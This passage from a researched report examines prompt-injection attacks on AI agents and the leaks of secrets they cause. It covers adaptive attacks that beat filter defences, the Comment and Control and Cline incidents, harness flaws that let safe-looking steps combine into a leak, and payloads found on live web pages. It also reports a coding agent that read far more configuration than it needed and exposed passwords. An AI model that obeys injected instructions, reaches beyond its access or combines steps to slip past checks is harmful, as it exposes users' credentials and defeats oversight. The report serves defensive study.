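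They decline to rank SecAlign, the separate channel and the undefended model, because each had only one run of 80 trials. That is sensible, but they overstate how much identical runs can differ. They put it at about 13 points, based on results of 51 and 64 leaks in 160 trials, but a difference of 13 leaks is only 8 percentage points. Even 13 points would not account for the gap of nearly 18 points between 21.2% and 38.8%. The separate channel may really have made things worse, although with only eight pages, one or two unusual ones could explain much of the gap.

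The test setup also has a large effect on the results. The undefended Llama model leaked in 62.5% of reworded attacks in the main experiment but in 21.2% here, after the researchers changed the program around it and the way they ran the model. *Heads of Security* (2026) found that SecAlign's good results also depend on such details. One published attack success rate for SecAlign, 0.5% on a set of tool-use tasks, comes from a setup that repeats the user's task after the outside text and counts unreadable answers as failed attacks. Repeating the task cut a basic attack's success rate on an undefended model from 46% to 10%, so it may partly explain SecAlign's low rate.

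Some attacks still succeed against later versions. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports that Meta-SecAlign-70B reduced the success rate of injections that act immediately from 18.7% to 0%. But 11.8% of injections designed to act later succeeded, and they all took effect when the user sent another message. By then the injected instruction was part of the conversation history and no longer in the outside data, where the model was trained to ignore instructions.

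*TRACER* (2026) found a similar weakness in models trained only against attacks that looked like follow-up messages. When the researchers presented the attacks as retrieved documents, the average success rate rose from 18% to 53%. During training, developers therefore need to vary where an injection appears as well as its content.

### Why the last two zeros were certain

The allowlist in Rahman and Kim's experiment permitted one host, and they counted a request as a leak only if it went to another host, so a correctly enforced list had to produce a result of 0%. The split, a simplified version of CaMeL, was almost as certain to succeed, because it gave the token only to the planner and the page only to the reader. Rahman and Kim acknowledge that both zeros follow from the design. They also give two accounts of the split's result on plain attacks, with no leaks in 100 trials in one place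 and one slip by the planner in another.

These zeros confirm that rewording a page is useless against a check that doesn't depend on the page. They don't show that an operator can build such a check correctly, or that the agent will still be useful. Rahman and Kim measured usefulness for the split in ten runs, and nine produced a summary with the page's main facts. Summarising is an easy case because the planner can decide what to do without knowing what the page contains.

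The experiment tested only a single decision step, so it does not show what happens when a blocked agent tries another route, as Devin did when its first commands failed, or when an agent sends a secret in several parts. Rahman and Kim expect their guards to be vulnerable to this. The experiment also did not include a case where the attacker could receive data at an approved host.

### The test on ChatGPT

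The researchers also put several of their pages online. Using their own account, they gave ChatGPT a fake secret and later in the same conversation asked it to summarise the pages. ChatGPT did not reveal the secret in any of 48 valid trials, but with so few trials the true leak rate for these pages could still be as high as 7.4%.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this test what prevented the leaks. ChatGPT might have been running a different model from the gpt-4o that Rahman and Kim tested directly. OpenAI might also have cleaned the page, run a separate classifier or given the model stricter instructions. The paper lists all these possibilities, but elsewhere it says that the model behind ChatGPT leaked on the same pages, which assumes that the model was the same. Rahman and Kim also looked for the secret only in ChatGPT's replies and did not use any connected apps, so the test provides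 little evidence about leaks through tools.

### When the secret has a legitimate destination

The token in this experiment had no legitimate use, so any request that contained it was a leak. A secret like Nadia's key is allowed to go to one host but not to others. Rahman and Kim consider this case harder and leave it for later work.

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar on newer models. Its agents held credentials for fictional services and had to decide whether a link led to the real service or an imitation. The attack was phishing, in which a site poses as a trusted one to collect credentials, and the pages contained no instruction to override the user's request. When the user supplied the link and asked the agent to log in, every model sent credentials to some false sites, from 19.9% of cases for Claude Sonnet 5 to 76.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Claude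 Opus 4.8 did so in 31.2% of cases.

When the user worded the request cautiously, GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell by 50.5 percentage points, but the share of genuine logins it completed also fell by 46.9 points. Giving the models each service's official domain and telling them to compare it with the link worked better, reducing leaks and increasing completed logins for five of the seven models. This check cut GPT-5-mini's leak rate from 71.9% to 22.4%.

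Many of the remaining leaks went to the correct hostname over an unencrypted connection, because the models compared only the hostnames. A program that enforces an allowlist would also have to check that the connection is encrypted.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

Apart from the encodings aimed at their own guards, Rahman and Kim used fixed attacks, which do not change with the defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker observes how the defended agent responds and revises the attack text. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks on 12 defences raised success rates from nearly 0% to more than 90%.

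That study assumed a powerful attacker who knew how each defence worked. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a weaker attacker, who did not know which defence was in place and learned only how often each injection succeeded. A language model used these success rates to revise the injection over six rounds. The table compares this adaptive attack with AgentDojo's fixed attack on an agent based on GPT-4o-mini.

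| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters outside text | 0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filters outside text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filters outside text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits actions to a plan based on the user's request | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard's perfect score against the fixed attack was a poor guide to its score against a revised one. A low attack success rate can also be due to the model rather than the defence. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against an undefended agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, so even a defence that blocked nothing would have looked excellent on that model.

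The filters did worst when the user let outside content decide what the agent should do, for example by asking it to do everything on an online to-do list. In those cases, the adaptive attack beat PIGuard 54.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% when the user specified the whole task. When outside content sets the task, an injection can look like an ordinary part of it, so a filter that searches for suspicious instructions may miss the injection.

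Defences that limit the agent's actions worked better. Against DRIFT and two similar systems, Progent and ROPE, attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time for every type of task. ROPE and CaMeL track where data came from, so rewording an injection does not change how they treat it if their policies are correct. These defences often reduce the share of harmless tasks the agent completes. DRIFT lowered it by 18 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini, and CaMeL caused the largest drop on four of the five models tested. Progent and ROPE lowered it by at most 7 points.

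A defence of this kind can still contain a part that attackers can influence. Progent, for example, uses a language model to update its rules during a task. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Progent's developers aimed adaptive attacks at that model and reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%.

SecAlign is more exposed because it relies entirely on the trained model. In *PISmith* (2026), Meta-SecAlign-8B resisted most fixed attacks, but an attacking model trained by trial and error succeeded on 87% of single attempts.

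An adaptive test can also mislead if the attacker is too weak. *RAISED* (2026) reports an adaptive attack on its own defence. In most configurations the attack never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. The researchers declined to count this as evidence of robustness, since a better attacker might have succeeded.

### A stronger attacker against current models

Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built a much stronger attacker from 16 agents that share notes and can make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. An attack succeeds if the target calls a tool unrelated to the user's request with almost exactly the right values. The researchers chose harmless calls, such as recording a health measurement during a tutoring task, to test whether a model follows injected instructions at all, separately from whether it recognises a dangerous action.

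The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt. The attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, and the researchers turned off the defences that Google runs outside its models.

| Target model | Resisted 150 attempts | Resisted all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
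| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gray Swan's tracker gives Argon an attack success rate of 2.3% within 15 attempts, while attackers here eventually succeeded in 34% of scenarios. The results are compatible because this attacker had far more attempts, received detailed feedback after each one and pursued harmless goals. A stranger who posts a comment on a forum would not see how Nadia's agent responded, but before posting he could practise on his own copy of an open-weight model or pay for access to the same commercial model.

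Argon's apparent robustness also depended on the model attacking it. Attacking agents powered by weaker models almost never beat Argon within 150 attempts. A test result can therefore become outdated when a more capable attacker appears, even if the defended model has not changed.

The researchers also ran a smaller test with Google's outside defences on. With 25 attempts per scenario, attacking agents powered by GLM-5.3 succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. In the main test, Gemini 3.6 Flash had resisted all attempts in only 1% of scenarios. However, the goals, the attacker and the number of attempts all differed between the two tests, so comparing them does not show how much the outside defences contributed.

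## What happened in shipped products and on the public web

Google's outside defences are typical of shipped products, which usually combine several layers of protection. Three layers that each stopped 90% of leaks would let through only one leak in 1,000 if they failed independently. But they all fail together if an attacker finds a route that every layer permits, and in 2026 researchers found such routes in coding agents from several large vendors.

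### Comment and Control

Many projects on GitHub use an agent to review proposed code changes or sort bug reports. The agent runs as a job in GitHub Actions, and the job's environment often contains an API key for the model and a token for the project. Such a job can start automatically when someone opens an issue or proposes a change, as Techzine reports in *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*. An outsider's text can then reach the agent without any user asking it to do anything.

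In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack on three of these agents. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped him. Guan named the attack Comment and Control, after the "command and control" servers that attackers use to direct hijacked machines. In his attack, GitHub itself carried both the instructions and the stolen credentials.

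| Agent | What it exposed | Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | An Anthropic API key and a GitHub token, in a comment on the proposed change | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | A Gemini API key, in a public comment | $1,337 |
| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | Four credentials, including tokens for GitHub and Copilot | $500 |

Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale. According to a timeline by Black & White Path in *Prompt Injection Threat*, it paid a bounty of $100. Google paid 13 times as much for a similar leak, so the bounties are a poor guide to how serious the flaws were.

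Guan, in an account that ThreatCluster reposted, calls Copilot's agent the most interesting of the three. GitHub had protected it with a filter on environment variables, a secret scanner and a network firewall, but the credentials still leaked through a channel that the agent was allowed to use. Like the other two agents, it also had defences in its model and prompt, so it combined some form of all four approaches.

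GitHub first described the problem as a known architectural limitation, then reopened the report and paid Guan. In March, it had published plans for more narrowly scoped secrets and a firewall for outgoing traffic in Actions. Checking hostnames alone would not have stopped this leak.

Not every project with such an agent was exposed. Outsiders usually propose changes from a fork, their own copy of the project, and by default GitHub withholds secrets from the jobs these proposals start. But most agent integrations use a different setting that supplies them, according to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*. Collaborators and people who can comment may also be able to reach the agent. In the Copilot attack, someone on the project had to assign the hostile issue to the agent, but the issue's instructions were hidden from human readers.

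Guan's tests show that three vendors had shipped the same weakness, and each vendor accepted the finding by paying for it. The tests don't give a success rate, and PointGuard AI's *AI Agents Read the Comments, Then Spill Secrets* reports no broad, confirmed exploitation at the time Guan published them.

### How safe decisions combine into a leak

Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, attacked agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that were running in the vendors' own repositories with default or recommended settings. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he argues that prompt injection only delivered the instructions. He attributes the layers failing together to flaws in the harness, the program that approves and runs the agent's tool calls.

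Suppose one check approves a command because it only reads data, and a later step publishes the job's output by default. Each decision is reasonable alone, but together they publish any key the command reads. A monitor that examines only the prompt misses this leak, and one that judges each action separately may miss it too.

Meged reported flaws in Anthropic's agent over several rounds. Anthropic patched each one and paid a bounty, and he says the fixes were neither inadequate nor lazy. But he also learned from each patch where the company now drew the line between safe and unsafe, and so where to look next. His final route to the secrets did not connect to an attacker's server and left no logs, so a destination check would have had nothing to block. According to PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD*, data in another of the leaks left through an approved domain,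 as in the Claude Cowork case.

Google's flaw was a simpler failure of enforcement. The operator had set a restriction, but Gemini CLI did not apply it when it ran a command. According to PointGuard AI, the program could also execute code before its sandbox had started. Google's advisory rates the flaw 10.0, the maximum severity, and describes the fix as an update to the "trust model". Meged prefers this description to separate bug reports because he thinks paying for one bypass at a time lets a vendor treat a shared design problem as closed.

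OpenAI's Codex runs in a sandbox that protects a list of file paths. In jobs with several stages and a shared workspace, one stage could write text that the next stage trusted, so an attacker's instructions could outlast the stage that first read them, much like the memory that Rehberger planted in Windsurf.

Meged wants the harness to check trust again wherever a later step uses the data. Taint tracking could do this, because the command's output would still carry the key's label when a later step tried to post it. Nobody appears to have tested this remedy on the three products. Meged says some vendors have made meaningful improvements, but he expects the pattern to persist until vendors change a design assumption they share.

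Meged builds agents for automated security testing at Novee, which benefits when customers worry about such flaws. The bounties and Google's advisory are therefore better evidence that the flaws were real than Novee's description. Press reports differ on which vendors had secrets stolen. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes secrets stolen from "the vendors' own repositories", whereas Help Net Security mentions stolen secrets only in Anthropic's case. PointGuard AI found no confirmed widespread exploitation of the flaws.

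### What strangers have planted on web pages

Researchers staged all these leaks. To find out what real attackers are doing, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds snapshots of two to three billion web pages a month. It used three steps:

1. A pattern search picked out pages with phrases common in prompt injections.
2. Gemini judged the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page.
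3. People reviewed the results.

The pattern search alone was of little use because most of its matches were harmless. Many were research papers and security articles about prompt injection.

Many of the genuine injections were pranks, such as instructions to change the agent's tone. Others asked agents to add context to a summary, promote a business or leave the site alone. Only a few tried to steal data, and Google found them less sophisticated than the rest. The example Google published looks like a site owner's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

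Google found 32% more malicious injections in its February 2026 snapshot than in its November 2025 one. The company gives no counts, so the increase could be small, such as from 25 pages to 33. Two snapshots are also too few to separate a trend from ordinary variation. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are now more valuable targets and attackers can use agents to work more cheaply.

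In the same week, the security company Forcepoint published ten injections that its researchers had found on live sites. Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, sorts them by intent:

| Apparent aim | Number of pages |
|---|---|
| Obtain an API key | 1 |
| Delete files | 1 |
| Make the agent pay or donate money | 2 |
| Send the agent to a site's administration page | 1 |
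| Stop the agent from answering | 2 |
| Promote the site or its author | 2 |
| Test whether agents obey | 1 |

The page with a request for an API key also contained an instruction not to reveal a "flag", the hacking-contest term for the hidden answer to a puzzle, so it may have been part of a game. Another injection contained instructions for agents to credit an author by name and mention cows repeatedly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes several of the examples as fairly innocuous. The payment attempts are harder to dismiss because one specified a $5,000 transfer and every step needed to make it.

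The ten pages show that someone wrote the instructions, but not that any agent followed them. They therefore support only part of Sewani's conclusion that attackers are actively using web injections as weapons and that each case ends in a real action. Sewani also takes similar wording on several sites as a sign of organised tools, although people could have copied it from public examples. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Forcepoint sells protection against such pages and ends its article by telling customers that its product blocks them.

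Both searches looked for familiar phrases, so they probably overstate how crude the attacks are. They likely missed disguised injections, which worked better than plain ones in Rahman and Kim's tests and may be more dangerous than the ones the searches found. Google also left out most social media, and neither search covered private email or documents.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August 2026 criminals were developing tools for injecting instructions into agents. This fits Google's forecast, but it doesn't show that anyone had used the tools to steal data.

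### Leaks with no attacker

Agents have exposed many real secrets by accident. When a user answers a Claude Code approval prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves a rule in a settings file in the project folder. If the rule records the exact command and the command contains a password, the file will contain the password. Anyone who publishes the project may publish that file with it.

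The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub for these files in 2026. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that Apiiro found 104,185 copies, of which 1,122, or about 1%, held at least one real secret. Those copies contained 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. When Apiiro included older versions of the files, shared settings and saved transcripts, it found a total of 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. Apiiro did not test whether the secrets still worked, but one organisation confirmed that its key had been live.

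Claude Code tells Git on the developer's machine to ignore the settings file, so Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, argued that people had created the exposed copies by hand and added them to their projects. But Apiiro points out that the ignore rule is not copied with the project, so it does not protect a copy on another computer. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that Claude co-authored the commit that added the file in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, so the agent evidently took part in many of these leaks, even if a person approved them.

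Cherny also recommended secret scanning. Apiiro's results show how far that would have helped:

| Scanner | Files flagged, out of 1,122 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks | 564 | 50% |
| TruffleHog | 643 | 57% |
| Either one | 907 | 81% |

Each scanner alone missed more than 40% of the files, but together they missed only 215. They often missed passwords typed into commands. Apiiro sells software security, so it has a commercial interest in showing that scanners miss things, but anyone can rerun these two on public files.

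An attack detector would not have helped, because these leaks involved no attacker. An allowlist would have let the files through to GitHub, where the developers meant to publish the rest of their code. A credential broker could have prevented many of the leaks, because the saved commands would have contained placeholders instead of real credentials. Users had been reporting the problem since August 2025, and Anthropic said it was looking into prevention, including basic secret scanning.

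In a smaller case, an agent read far more than it needed without instructions from any outsider. *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that repeatedly read whole configuration files over ten sessions and exposed production passwords and tokens for a personnel system. During a routine code review, it could not find its configuration file, so it read all the computer's environment variables.

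The account comes from NordLayer, which sells security products, and the "confession" is weak evidence. A language model can write a convincing description of its actions even when it is inaccurate, so an investigator would need the session logs. Reading a password into a session also does not in itself give it to a thief, although the saved transcripts that Apiiro found show how the password can spread later.

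### The stolen Cline token

The closest thing to a confirmed theft through an injected agent happened to Cline, a widely used coding agent. On 17 February 2026, an unauthorised party used a stolen token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line program on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Cline confirmed this in *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026). The only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, another agent, on the user's computer.

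The likely way in was an agent that Cline used to sort GitHub issues. Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that anyone with a GitHub account could inject instructions into it between 21 December 2025 and 9 February 2026. Even if the agent's job did not hold the publishing token, an attacker could use the agent to tamper with stored files that were later loaded by a separate publishing job that did. Meged warns about this kind of handoff, in which an untrusted job passes data to a more privileged one. Cline used different tokens for test versions and official releases, but both gave the same access.

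*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* gives a timeline that makes this route plausible. It shows an account named "glthub-actions", with an l where "github" has an i, opening and closing test issues in Cline's repository by 31 January. Khan published his findings on 9 February, after his private warnings went unanswered. Cline removed the vulnerable job about half an hour later, but the stolen token still worked eight days afterwards.

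Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the release to an unknown actor who exploited the same flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. The vulnerable job was gone by then, so if the thief got the token through the injection, the injection must have happened earlier, and 17 February is when the thief used the token. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Khan says he tested the attack only on a copy of the project. The Hacker News (2026) reported at the time that nobody knew who was responsible or what they wanted.

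The theft of the token is therefore certain, and injection is the most likely explanation. The timing and the test issues fit but are circumstantial. A report quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) states the injection as fact and puts downloads at about 4,000 before the package was withdrawn. Downloads are not the same as infected machines, since automated systems download packages too. A researcher at Endor Labs, another security company, rated the overall impact as low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the script did not start its background service.

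Afterwards, Cline revoked the token and switched to temporary credentials for publishing, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. A thief could not have kept a temporary credential for eight days and then used it.

In a second case, Forever Security found an instruction file for AI agents in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. The file told any agent that read it to install malware and send out session tokens. The company says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage, and it reproduced the attack with Codex and Claude Code. It could not determine how the file got there but suspects that a compromised website made the browser download it. The evidence comes from this one company, which has not shown that the attacker received a token.

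As of December 2026, there appears to be no well-documented public case of a theft like the one in Nadia's example, where an agent reads a stranger's web page and sends its user's keys to an outside server. The lack of public cases is limited reassurance, because victims may never notice such a leak. Thieves also have simpler methods. In September 2025, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud infected npm packages and searched victims' computers for keys using TruffleHog, a scanner made for defenders.
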